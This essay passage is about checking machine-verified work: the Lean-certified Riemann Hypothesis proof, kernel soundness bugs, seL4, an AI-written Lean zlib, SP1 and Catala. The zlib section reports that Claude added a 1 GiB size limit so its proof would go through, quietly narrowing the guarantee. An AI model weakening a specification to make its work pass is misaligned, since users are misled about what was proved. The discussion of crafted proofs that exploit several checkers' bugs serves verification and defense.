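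The communities' certificate covers only Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis`. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician who ran many of the checks and kept a public log of them, used a comparison tool to confirm that the library proves five main theorems as he specified them, including some about the generalized hypothesis. A person still has to decide whether the statements about the generalized hypothesis match the textbook version, and neither the certificate nor the press reports on Sutherland's log name an expert who has checked this.

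The generalized statement also needs more care. With modulus 2, one of the L-functions is

1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ + … = (1 − 1/2ˢ) · ζ(s).

The first factor on the right is zero whenever 2ˢ = 1, which happens at s ≈ 9.06i, where the real part is 0. A formal statement that copied the classical one and excluded only −2, −4, −6 and so on would therefore be false. Textbooks usually avoid this problem by considering only zeros with real part strictly between 0 and 1.

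No sound checker would accept a proof of the false version. The greater risk is a version with too many exclusions, which would be true but weaker than the textbook hypothesis. A specialist could probably check for this in an hour or two, because Loeffler and Stoll's project had already supplied the L-functions.

### Compiling and comparing the library

Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files without errors. Dozens of other people also compiled the library and, according to the joint statement, obtained the same export, a file containing the full raw proof. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that a separate build on a machine with no network connection reproduced this file byte for byte. The file is more than 61.5 billion bytes long. Alpöge's source files total about 239 million bytes, according to a count in International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician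 Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

The checkers worked from the export because it contains no programs. Compiling the library runs tactics that Alpöge and Claude supplied, but even hostile tactics could not harm a second computer that only reads the exported data.

The matching files do not show that the source code is harmless, since malicious code could behave the same way on every machine. But the most such code could do is put a bad proof into the export, where the checkers could still reject it.

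To answer Buzzard's third question, members of the community wrote a file stating the Riemann Hypothesis that imports only Mathlib. Comparator, which checks a proved theorem against a trusted statement file, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem has the same statement, as did the comparison function of con-leche, a separately written checker. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it does not assume the hypothesis itself. Head Topics reports that Sutherland also examined whether the proof yields other propositions equivalent to the hypothesis, which would give number theorists more familiar statements to examine.

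### Bugs in the kernel

Buzzard's fourth question mattered because Lean's developers had repaired two soundness bugs in July 2026, flaws that could make the kernel accept a false theorem. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, according to Lean's release notes. That bug did not affect comparator, but the second did, as Lean (2026) acknowledged on 28 July.

The second bug came to light through a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, produced with AI assistance, that contained no `sorry`. It relied on a gap in how the kernel checked one unusual kind of definition. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem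 for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False` three days later, and the developers pushed a fix one hour after his report.

Nanoda, the outside checker that comparator can run alongside Lean's kernel, did not have this bug. But Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both the kernel bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda that its developers had only just fixed. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual argument for using several checkers, which is that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. This is a good argument when mistakes are honest, but someone who sets out to deceive can look for a different bug in each checker and exploit them all in one file, though every added checker makes this harder.

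By November, many checkers were available. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests them against one another, lists checkers written in Rust, C++, Java, Fortran and COBOL. The table's times for Mathlib come from the site's page *Test "mathlib"*.

| Checker | Time for Mathlib alone | Result for the Riemann proof by 22 November |
|---|---|---|
| nanoda | 16.0 minutes | Accepted the full export in 27 minutes 42 seconds |
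| con-leche | 17.0 minutes | Accepted the full export |
| Lean's official kernel | 33.7 minutes | Accepted every file separately; a check of the full export was still running |
| lean4lean | 40.3 minutes | Accepted all 175,187 files |

The two columns come from different computers. Nanoda ran on the Riemann proof with 80 threads, so it could work on up to 80 parts at once. Head Topics reports that con-leche took 3 minutes 15 seconds on the Riemann proof. That is hard to believe unless the hardware was very different, because con-leche took 17 minutes on Mathlib alone.

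The sources also differ slightly on whether the official kernel had finished checking the exported proof. The joint statement of 21 November lists it among the programs that had done so, but according to Menow's *Claude face à Riemann*, Sutherland's log still marked some full checks as in progress the next afternoon. Another volunteer may have finished first, or the statement may refer to the separate files. The discrepancy makes little practical difference, since nanoda and con-leche had accepted the complete export.

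### A checker with a proof of its own

If Lean's logical rules contained a contradiction, every checker that followed them correctly would accept false theorems, and adding more such checkers would not help. In 2019, Mario Carneiro proved that the rules of an earlier version of Lean were sound. The first version of the *Lean4Lean* (2024) paper notes that this proof no longer applies directly because Lean 4 added features that change the theory. It treats this as a warning that developers need a process that prevents or corrects mistakes, since they can't avoid such gaps just by trying harder than their predecessors.

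Lean4Lean is a checker written in Lean itself, so people can prove theorems about it. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2026) reports a proof that parts of the kernel are correct. The work had already exposed one soundness bug, which has since been fixed.

According to the joint statement, there are formal proofs that two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, will never accept an invalid proof. These soundness proofs are relative to set theory, which means that the guarantee holds if set theory is free of contradictions. Lean's logic is as strong as standard set theory plus the assumption that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations. Few mathematicians expect to find a contradiction in this stronger theory.

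Such a guarantee covers the logic and the checking method, but not a faulty processor or a bug in the compiler that built the checker. Repeating the check on other machines, with checkers written in other languages, helps reduce those risks. An expert also has to read the soundness theorem of con-leche or con-ron, because it too is a formal statement that might not mean what it seems to mean. That reading is part of K, since every later proof can use the same checker.

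The people who certified Alpöge's proof build and maintain Lean, so they have a stake in its reputation. A sceptic doesn't have to rely on them, because third parties wrote several of the checkers and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the runs.

### An estimate of the hours

Nobody seems to have counted the hours that experts spent between 20 and 22 November. The figures below are guesses, except for the number of people who compiled the library, where "dozens" is taken as 40.

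| Work | People | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading the statement and isolating it in a file | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Setting up the main checks and following them | 5 | 12 | 60 |
| Repeating the compilation | 40 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Discussing the results and writing the joint statement | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| All of the above | | | 152 |

This is about a month's work for one person. If every guess were too low by a factor of three, the total would be 456 hours, or three months. At the 300 lines an hour assumed earlier for Mathlib's reviewers, reading the code would take about 57,900 hours, or 32 working years. Alpöge also has a machine-written version of more than 250,000 pages in ordinary mathematical language. Refereeing that at 1.5 hours a page would take 375,000 hours, or more than 200 working years.

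Most of the 152 hours were spent on repeated work. One expert with access to a powerful machine could have read the definition, run comparator and a checker with a soundness proof, and looked at the results in perhaps 15 hours. Dozens of people joined in because this was the most famous open problem in mathematics. They would probably not join in for a lemma in a new preprint, even if its proof were just as long.

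The length of the proof did add a little human work. Five of the 175,187 files at first exceeded lean4lean's step limit, so somebody had to raise the limit and rerun them. A proof ten times as long might produce 50 such interruptions, which would add some hours of technical work but hardly any work for a number theorist.

On the day of the announcement, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* predicted that the review would take weeks. It took about a day because Mathlib's definition, comparator and most of the checkers already existed. The 152 hours don't include the years of work that went into the definition and these programs.

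### A proof that nobody understands

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understands it yet. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of something being amiss was "approximately zero". The certificate establishes that the hypothesis is true without giving mathematicians a reason they can follow.

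Alpöge has described the main idea in a four-page note. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method uses the fact from school algebra that a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, if a zero of multiplicity m counts m times. For example, if a polynomial of degree 1,000 has a zero of multiplicity 10 at every point of some set, the set can contain at most 100 points. The difficulty is to construct a polynomial of fairly low degree that has a zero of high multiplicity at every point of interest.

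Derivatives measure the multiplicity of a zero, and whole numbers have no useful equivalent of a derivative. Alpöge writes that a long chain of "theta lifts" can take its place. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another. The argument has to bound a sum over primes, and he credits Claude with working out that the chain's length must be roughly the square root of that sum's size. He expects this step to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

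His account may be wrong in places. He took parts of it from a machine-written summary and warns in a footnote that they "might make zero sense". A journal would not accept a paper with such a warning, but the certificate is unaffected because the checkers used the Lean files, not the note. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, he acknowledged presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

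He chose not to publish the 250,000 pages, which he called a "massive unreadable travesty", and plans to write a proper exposition, which could be far shorter. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that in October OpenAI released a 49-page proof of a weaker form of the hypothesis. A few weeks later Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had reduced the argument to half a page. If Alpöge's draft shrank by the same factor of 98, it would still be about 2,550 pages, more than eight times the text of the Kepler proof that exhausted its referees. There is no particular reason to expect the same factor, but Radziwiłł's result suggests that the length of a machine-written proof's first version is a poor guide to how long the argument has to be.

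Somebody has to understand a proof before shortening it in this way. According to Superinteressante, Terence Tao uses the term "penumbra" for the knowledge an author gathers while working on a proof, such as which approaches failed and why. Authors usually pass some of it on, if only through what they choose to emphasize. Alpöge's files contain 17 million lines without this guidance.

Formal proofs can help people understand an argument. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, people wrote the proof and simplified it as they went. Peter Scholze described the software as "an assistant in navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is" (quoted in Lean, 2026). But Johan Commelin's team still verified the argument without fully understanding it.

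### Uses that need only correctness

Mathematicians can use the result without understanding why it holds. Many theorems in number theory assume the generalized hypothesis, and a proof of it removes that assumption. In computer science, Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers in 1976, and the proof that it always gives the right answer assumes the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. A test that needs no such assumption has existed since 2002, but it is slower. For Miller's test, the certified proof is as useful as a readable one would be, provided that the library's statement of the generalized hypothesis is correct.

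Other hopes for a proof depend on its ideas. Mathematicians have a partial dictionary for translating between some branches of their subject. Hector Pasten, who works at a university in Chile, expects a proof that people understand to supply the missing entries. International Business Times repeats his description of the result as "something like a Rosetta Stone". Nobody can work out the missing entries by reading the export file.

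Tao had discussed this difference before the announcement. In a lecture on 9 October, he argued that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, and that optimizing for it alone has become "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics" (The Indian Express, *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*). When Alpöge's proof appeared, Tao said it would take some time to digest. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their statement by looking forward to work that explains the new ideas.

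The Association for Human Mathematics went further and published a protest questioning whether work of this kind should count as an advance in the discipline at all. ENTER.CO reports that other researchers dismissed this as a guild defending its territory. The protest is partly right, because a field whose members can't explain its main results would be worse off, even if every result were true. But mathematicians have relied on unexplained theorems before, and a proof they know to be correct is a much better starting point for finding an explanation than a conjecture is.

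The announcement came a day after Anthropic's shares began trading, which gave outsiders another reason for suspicion. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and denied any cynical motive. An author's reputation and motives affect how carefully referees read an ordinary proof. The communities checking this one had planned for possible malicious code anyway, and would have run the same checks if a stranger had posted the files.

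### The Clay Institute's rules and a second claim

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, still listed the Riemann Hypothesis as unsolved when Menow consulted its page. The institute considers a prize only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have then passed, and the mathematical community has generally accepted the result. The files on Alpöge's website do not yet meet the publication requirement. If he published a readable account at the end of 2027, for example, the institute could consider it no earlier than the end of 2029.

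General acceptance may be hard to judge. Many mathematicians already accept that the hypothesis is true because of the certificate. If the institute also expects specialists to have followed the argument, someone must first write it up as a paper, which will take specialists as long to read as any other.

In the same week, Ravi Vakil, a professor at Stanford and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted another proof of the generalized hypothesis, by the Stanford postdoctoral researcher Alessandro Masullo. Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l'hypothèse de Riemann* reports that Masullo spent twelve years on it and used no AI. He wrote it for human readers and has no Lean version, so it was too early to know whether the proof holds. Referees can use Alpöge's library to confirm that the conclusion is true, at least for Dirichlet L-functions. But an invalid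 argument can reach a true conclusion, so they will still have to read Masullo's proof step by step.

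## Verified software: the seL4 kernel and a compression library in Lean

A proof assistant's kernel can check a proof that a program meets its specification, a formal description of what the program must do, just as it checks a proof about primes. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis before Alpöge proved it. But a library seldom contains the specification for a particular program, so somebody has to write one and an expert has to read it.

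### From a specification to the code of seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system, which controls the computer's memory and what other programs may do with it. (It has no connection with the kernel of a proof assistant.) A single bug there can undermine everything else on the machine. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, reported what they believed was the first proof that a complete, general-purpose microkernel does exactly what its specification describes. They wrote the proof in Isabelle/HOL.

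| Part | Size | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code | 2.2 person-years, including a prototype |
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines | 4 person-months |
| Executable specification | 13,000 lines, translated from the prototype | 3 person-months |
| Proof, with its libraries | 200,000 lines | about 20 person-years |

About nine of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimates that the proof would fill 3,500 sheets of A4.

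The abstract specification describes what each operation does but not how the code does it. The executable specification adds the algorithms and data structures. For example, the abstract scheduler may pick any thread (a running piece of a program) that is ready, or leave the processor idle. The executable version must pick ready threads in order of priority, and the C code does this with queues.

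Klein and colleagues proved that the C code refines the executable specification, meaning that the specification allows every step the code can take. They also proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one. The C code therefore refines the abstract specification, so an expert can study that specification instead of the code.

An abstract specification can allow more than a reader expects. A microkernel that always left the processor idle would satisfy the scheduling rule above. Anyone who cares about priorities also has to read the executable specification.

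### Reading 4,900 lines

The abstract specification is 4,900 lines long. At an invented rate of 100 lines an hour, an expert would take 49 hours to read it, about 300 times the ten minutes assumed for Fermat's Last Theorem. In the formula s + D + K/N, nearly all of this time belongs to D, the new definitions, because few other theorems use seL4's definitions. A longer proof would not change the number of lines the expert has to read.

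At the same rate, reading the C code would take 87 hours, so reading the specification instead saves less than half the time. Klein and colleagues' comparison is more favourable to the specification, which they put at a third of the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation. They also say its concepts are simpler to reason about.

The proof also exposed faults that readers and testers had missed. Student projects and porting the kernel to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the code before the C proof began in earnest. The proof uncovered another 144, many of them simple typos or misreadings of the specification. Some could have crashed the system or let an attacker in.

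Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could describe their theorem as showing that the code has "precisely the same bugs" as the specification. The first refinement proof led them to make about 300 changes to the abstract specification and about 200 to the executable one, and about half of these changes related to bugs in the algorithms or design. The proof could expose these bugs because the two levels disagreed or an operation broke a rule that the rest of the system relied on, but it could not expose wrong behaviour that was specified consistently. According to the seL4 website, the developers therefore still test verified code to confirm that the interface does what they intended.

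Some users can read less than a description of every operation. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes further proofs that seL4 enforces access rights and can stop one program from learning another's secrets. These theorems are closer than that description to what a customer wants, but they hold only under certain conditions. The protection of data fails, for example, if whoever sets up the system gives two components that should be isolated write access to each other. The expert must read these conditions and check them against the system the customer runs.

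### Assumptions below the C code

In 2009 Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware, the cache management and about 1,200 lines of boot code were correct. By 2014 they no longer had to assume this of the compiler, because automatic tools had compared the compiled machine code with the C code, but the other assumptions remained. A verified program depends on them every time it runs, whereas a theorem about prime numbers doesn't depend on them once it has been checked.

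According to the seL4 website, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of use. Over the same period, the developers found small defects in every unverified part, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. This is the project's own account, but anyone who found a defect in the verified code could publish it.

### A compression library and its round trip

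seL4 needed a team of specialists. In 2026 an AI system produced a verified program with little human help. Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes an experiment by Kim Morrison, who works with him on Lean. Claude converted zlib, a compression library that countless programs use, from C to Lean. It wrote a readable Lean version, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and then stated and proved theorems about it. With the names and the size limit abbreviated, the main one is:

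```
theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (small : data.size < 2 ^ 30) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

Here `data` is any sequence of bytes, `level` is the compression setting, and `.ok data` means that decompression succeeds and returns `data`. So compressing any data smaller than 1 GiB (2³⁰ bytes) and then decompressing it returns the original data. Pant (2026), in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, gives the proof's length as 32,000 lines.

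Testing could not establish this. There are about 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible ten-byte inputs alone, and a computer trying a billion per second would need 38 million years to get through them. The theorem covers all of them at every setting, and every longer input below the limit. Senjak (2018) had already proved in Coq, now called Rocq, that a compressor was the inverse of its decompressor, and believed that proof was the first of its kind. The newer result stands out because a general-purpose AI model wrote both the program and the proof.

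However, a program that compresses nothing also satisfies the equation:

```
def compress (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) : ByteArray := data
def decompress (data : ByteArray) : Except String ByteArray := .ok data
```

This compressor and its decompressor both return their input unchanged, so the round trip always recovers the original input. The one-time-pad theorem at the start had the same weakness, since it also held for a cipher that left the message unchanged.

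Requiring the output to be shorter than the input would not help, because no compressor can do that for every input. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings, including the empty one. If every string of n bits became shorter, two of them would share an output, and the decompressor could not recover both. Users want a library that shrinks the files they have, and they measure to find out whether it does.

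The theorem also doesn't require the zlib format. If a compressor wrote its output backwards and its decompressor read it backwards, the round trip would succeed, but no other program could open the files. The Lean version passes zlib's own tests, which is good evidence that it uses the right format, though tests cover only selected inputs.

A third gap is that the theorem covers the decompressor only on this compressor's output. It does not establish how the decompressor handles damaged or malicious files, or valid files that another program compressed differently. It also sets no limit on time or memory.

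A reader who skips the definitions of `compress` and `decompress` cannot rule out that both functions return their input unchanged. An expert can skip reading a program only if its specification excludes every program the expert would reject. One way to strengthen this specification would be to write a slow, simple decoder from the published description of the format and prove that the fast decoder always agrees with it. An expert would then compare the simple decoder with the standard. Even that comparison takes judgement, as the title of Nayuki's *Unspecified edge cases in the DEFLATE standard* suggests (DEFLATE is the compression method inside zlib).

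The 1 GiB limit came from Claude, not from the person who wanted the library. De Moura explains that Claude's proof used a cap on the number of steps, known as fuel, and that Claude chose a size limit that let it complete the proof. He thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit. It is harmless for someone compressing emails, but a backup file can easily exceed it. A challenge file for comparator, written before the proof, would have kept Claude from adding the condition.

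### Faults outside the proof

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post by kirancodes, describes a later bug hunt that tested the limits of the library's guarantee. Kirancodes gave the library to a Claude agent, with the theorems and documentation removed so that the agent would not learn the code was verified and give up early. The agent used fuzzing, running the program on enormous numbers of altered inputs to find one that makes it fail. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and tried 105,823,818 inputs.

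They found no memory faults in the verified code, but two faults outside it. The first was in the library's code for opening ZIP archives. No theorems had been proved about this code. A 156-byte file could list the size of its compressed data as several exabytes. The program used that figure without checking it, tried to allocate that much memory, and crashed. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the listed size with the size of the file.

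The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the code that supports every running Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, but it kept the total in a 64-bit number, which wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴. When n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum 2⁶⁴ + 23 became 23. The runtime then reserved about 23 bytes and tried to read a file of almost any length into them, overwriting the memory beyond. Lean (2026) fixed this on 14 April, and the same request now produces an out-of-memory error.

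This runtime bug could not make a false theorem pass the check, unlike the proof-kernel faults that worried people before the Riemann proof. The round-trip theorem still held for the functions as Lean's logic defines them. But users run compiled code, and a runtime bug can make that code behave differently. For software, K therefore includes vetting the compiler, the runtime and the machine.

The verified code's clean result over 105 million fuzzing runs is less impressive than it sounds, because the fuzzers mostly looked for crashes and memory errors. Lean's type system rules out many of those even without a proved round-trip theorem. That protection is still an advantage over C. The recent repairs listed in zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* include a fix for a function that could write up to 8 MB past the end of a buffer in every version from 1.2.8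 to 1.3.2.

Researchers saw a similar pattern in CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof. As kirancodes recalls, a large testing campaign in 2011 found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimizations. An expert who accepts a verified program therefore needs both the theorem and a list of the parts it covers.

### SP1 and a public standard for processors

Nobody had written a formal standard for the compression library to meet, but one exists for RISC-V, a public processor design. The official RISC-V model, written in a language called Sail, describes what each machine instruction does, and a tool translates the model into Lean.

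The company Succinct used this model to verify SP1 Hypercube, a virtual machine that runs RISC-V programs. SP1 also produces a short cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly, so that users of networks such as Ethereum can accept the result without rerunning it. To produce the proof, SP1 records each step as a row of numbers that must satisfy certain equations. If the equations were too loose, someone could obtain a cryptographic proof of a false result, which the Lean theorems are meant to rule out. For example, the theorem for addition is that if a row satisfies the equations and matches the machine's state before the step, it leads to the same new state as the official ADD instruction.

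Succinct announced in *SP1 Hypercube Is Now Live on Mainnet* that it and its partners had verified all 62 instructions against the official model. In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, published by the Ethereum Foundation, Gunton (2026) found complete and correct proofs for 51 of them and problems with the other 11.

| Problem | Instructions | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| No theorem | LUI, AUIPC, LD | Comparing the theorems with the list of instructions |
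| A `sorry` in the proof | LB, LBU | `#print axioms` |
| A `sorry`, and the wrong amount of data | LH, LHU, LW, LWU | `#print axioms` for the first, reading for the second |
| Contradictory assumptions | SLTI | Reading, or trying to prove `False` from them |
| An assumption that excludes valid inputs | JALR | Reading, or running the standard's tests |

The JALR instruction adds two numbers and jumps to the resulting address. The RISC-V standard requires the processor to set the last binary digit of the sum to zero before jumping, so a sum of 4,097 means a jump to 4,096. SP1 skipped this step, checked whether 4,097 was divisible by 4, and crashed because it was not. The theorem for JALR assumed that the sum was always divisible by 4, so it held even though SP1 handled this case wrongly. The official RISC-V tests exposed the bug, and Succinct fixed it. Gunton thinks the practical effect was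 probably small because compilers rarely produce such jumps.

Alex Hicks then had an AI agent list every theorem with its assumptions and compare them with the standard. The agent found that a copying error made the theorem for SLTI require the same number to be both 0 and 1. It also found that the specifications for LH and LW, which load two and four bytes, described loading a single byte. If SP1 loads the right number of bytes, nobody could have completed those proofs, so the `sorry` may have hidden the mistake.

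Two mechanical checks, a comparison of lists and a search for `sorry`, would have flagged nine of the 11 instructions. Someone had to read the theorems or run tests to find the problems with the other two, SLTI and JALR. Succinct and its partners had also added four axioms, such as the assumption that a memory-protection feature was switched off. These were reasonable descriptions of how SP1 runs, but comparator would accept them only if the user listed them. Each also takes some reading to check.

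The public standard still saves a lot of work. Experts who check SP1 don't need to decide what ADD should do, because the people who maintain RISC-V have settled that. Reading 62 theorems at an assumed 15 minutes each takes 15.5 hours, most of it spent on the assumptions that connect SP1 with the standard. Two other virtual machines, Pico and OpenVM, use the same standard, so vetting the official model once serves all three. Nethermind's *From CertiPlonk to zkVMs* describes work on Pico against the same official specification. Axiom, a different company from Axiom Math, reports that proofs for all 45 OpenVM instructions uncovered no bugs in OpenVM's equations.

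These specifications also stay the same size however long the programs on the virtual machine are, because a program of a billion steps uses the same few dozen instructions as one of ten steps. Proving that all the steps fit together takes further theorems, and Succinct's announcement listed some of the machinery for this as an assumption. The OpenVM proofs cover memory consistency, so a later project can close at least part of that gap.

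### Why specifications grow

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem hasn't changed since 1637. It is famous partly because mathematicians tend to remember and pass on questions they can state in a sentence. When somebody wants to know more, they pose a new problem instead of changing the old one.

A program's specification grows as users ask for more features. A ZIP library that handles a single block of data can have a one-line round-trip theorem. If the library also stores folders, the specification has to describe file names, dates and permissions. Encryption requires a definition of who can read what, and repairing damaged archives requires a definition of how much of the data should be recovered. Each feature adds to the specification that people must read, and the features affect each other. For instance, someone must decide whether encryption also hides the file names.

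Ten features form 45 pairs that could interact, and 40 features form 780. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each feature's description takes an hour to read and that a fifth of the pairs take another half hour each.

| Features | Pairs | Hours to read the specification |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 14.5 |
| 20 | 190 | 39 |
| 40 | 780 | 118 |

A system with four times as many features takes about eight times as long to read. A good design shortens the reading by reducing interactions between features, which is one reason microkernels leave so much to other programs.

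Klein and colleagues measured how new features affected the proof of seL4, but not how long their specifications took to read. A new operation that combined a few existing ones took a day to build and less than a week of work to prove. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces took one and a half to two person-years to verify, because many properties had to hold for the whole system, not only the new parts. A later change to how programs reply to messages affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year, because it broke rules that other parts relied on.

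AI may well take over most of this work, but an expert still has to understand how a change affects the permitted behaviour. That is also likely to take longest for the changes that interact most with the rest of the system.

If the ratio of specification to code stayed the same as in seL4, a program of ten million lines would need a specification of about 5.6 million lines. Reading it at 100 lines an hour would take about 31 working years. But the ratio varies, and the Lean model of Amazon's Cedar is about a ninth as long as its Rust program. Users may also be content with a few important properties instead of a full description. One of Cedar's properties, according to Pant, is that the system must deny any request that a policy forbids, even if another policy permits it.

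### Components with short or standard specifications

This growth does not occur in many of the programs that others depend on most. A compiler has to translate a program without changing what it does. Stating this formally requires definitions of the source language and the machine language, which every compiler for that pair can share. The RISC-V model is already such a definition for processors. In cryptography, a public standard usually defines the cipher, and implementers have no reason to extend it. De Moura proposes starting with components of this kind, including compression libraries and the parsers that read web traffic.

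He also suggests using a slow, obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. However complicated an AI system makes the fast program, the expert reads only the slow one. The amount of expert checking therefore does not grow with the length of the fast program, and later speed improvements need not lengthen the specification.

Verified parts can also be combined. For example, a proof about a web server can rely on the specification of a compression library. The library's specification is then an intermediate step, like Claude's lemmas for Fermat's theorem, and someone who cares only about the server can skip it. The server's specification still has to describe everything that matters to its users.

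These points answer much of the objection for low-level software, where bugs usually do the most damage. They answer less of it for an accounting package or a social network, whose behaviour comes from thousands of separate decisions.

A short specification can also leave out something important. De Moura gives the example of encryption code that computes the right answers but takes slightly longer for some secret keys than for others. An attacker who measures the time can learn about the key. The code meets any specification that covers only its answers, so an expert has to know about this kind of attack and ask for a theorem about timing as well.

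### AI-written proofs about software in 2026

Short of a full specification, a programmer can ask for a theorem about one delicate part of a program. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes this for a decompressor for Zstandard, a newer compression format. The decompressor builds a table of states, and each state tells it which symbol to output, how many bits to read, and where to go next. The theorem has four clauses:

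- the table has the right size;
- each symbol has the right number of states for its frequency;
- every step leads to a valid state;
- for each symbol that can occur, exactly one of its states can lead to any given next state.

In the post's example, a table assigns five of its 16 states to the symbol B. Each of the five leads to a different range of states: 0–1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–11 or 12–15. Together these ranges cover every state exactly once, as the fourth clause requires.

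Several AI models could prove this theorem in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription, although they had to rewrite some of the code. For comparison, the post cites the seL4 team's finding that proving took about ten times as much effort as design and programming. However, the four clauses don't fix the order of the symbols in the table, so a decompressor that arranged them differently could satisfy all four and still misread files compressed by other programs. The blogger therefore also ran the three sample tables from the Zstandard specification as ordinary tests.

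The same post gives reasons to doubt that these methods will scale easily. When a program has strong guarantees, a small change can require changes throughout it, and in a larger system the proofs may become too hard even for current models. An attempt to verify machine code in the same way worked only for tiny functions.

Signal Shot, a larger public project now under way, aims to verify the Signal messaging protocol and the Rust program that implements it. Signal runs it with the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean's developers. A tool called Aeneas translates Rust into Lean, so the project can attempt proofs about the Rust program itself. Cedar's engineers instead test their Rust program against a model. An expert relying on Signal Shot's result will have to trust the translation and read the definition of security, including what it assumes an attacker can see and do.

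Cade Metz of the New York Times reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and several startups hope to verify the world's software with AI and Lean. One startup, &Truth, is building systems meant to do in hours or days what takes experts years. But Metz also reports that training AI to verify code is much harder than training it for mathematics, that somebody has to write the specification first, and that designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong once people use an application.

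Pant, who leads formal-verification teams at Amazon, says "humans own the specification, and machines own the code and proof". A person may write the specification in ordinary language and have an AI model formalize it, but then someone must review the formal version or test it on examples. Pant says coding agents can produce hundreds or thousands of proposed changes a week. Suppose a company gets 1,000 a week, and 100 of them change the specification. If each of those takes an hour to review, the company needs about three people to review them. Experts don't need to read the other 900 if the specification is strong enough and the proofs pass.

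## Benefit law and physical systems: when no agreed formal statement exists

A software company can decide for itself what its program must do. An office that pays family benefits has to follow a law written in ordinary language, and engineers who want a guarantee about a power grid need a description of how the grid behaves. For both the benefits office and the power grid, experts have to settle the formal statement before a proof is useful. Bloom had to choose between two versions of Erdős problem 124, but both were exact.

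### A tax rule and its exception

Some laws are already close to being programs, since they compute an amount of money from a household's income and number of children. Mistakes in the software that implements them can harm the people who depend on it. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) describes three failed attempts to modernize the French military pay system, which involves 174 bonuses and supplements, and reports that some military spouses received a paycheck of 3 cents.

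Merigoux and his colleagues worked with lawyers to design Catala, a programming language for laws of this kind. A lawyer and a programmer go through the statute together. The lawyer explains what each paragraph means, the programmer writes the code for it directly below its text, and the lawyer reviews the code. A compiler then translates the code into an ordinary programming language. Merigoux and his colleagues used the proof assistant F* to prove that the central steps of this translation are correct. The proof doesn't cover the step from the statute to the Catala code, which only a lawyer can check.

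Their main example is Section 121 of the US tax code, about the profit from selling a home. Sellers who owned the home and lived in it for at least two of the past five years pay no tax on the first $250,000 of profit. For some married couples the limit is $500,000. In shortened form, the code for the two limits is:

```
definition gain_cap equals $250,000

exception definition gain_cap
  under condition paragraph_A_applies
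  consequence equals $500,000
```

The condition `paragraph_A_applies` is true if the couple files a joint tax return, at least one spouse owned the home for long enough, both lived there for long enough, and neither used the exemption for another sale in the previous two years. The word `exception` gives the second definition priority over the first. Without it, both limits would apply to such a couple, and the program would stop with an error.

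Statutes usually state the general case first and add exceptions later, sometimes after many paragraphs. Logicians study this pattern as default logic, in which a conclusion holds unless an exception applies. Unlike a new theorem in mathematics, a new sentence in a statute can therefore overturn an earlier conclusion. The table applies Section 121 to a profit of $400,000, assuming nobody used the exemption recently.

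| Sellers | Limit | Taxable profit |
|---|---|---|
| A single person who owned the home and lived there for three years | $250,000 | $150,000 |
| A couple who both lived there for three years, though only one owned it | $500,000 | $0 |
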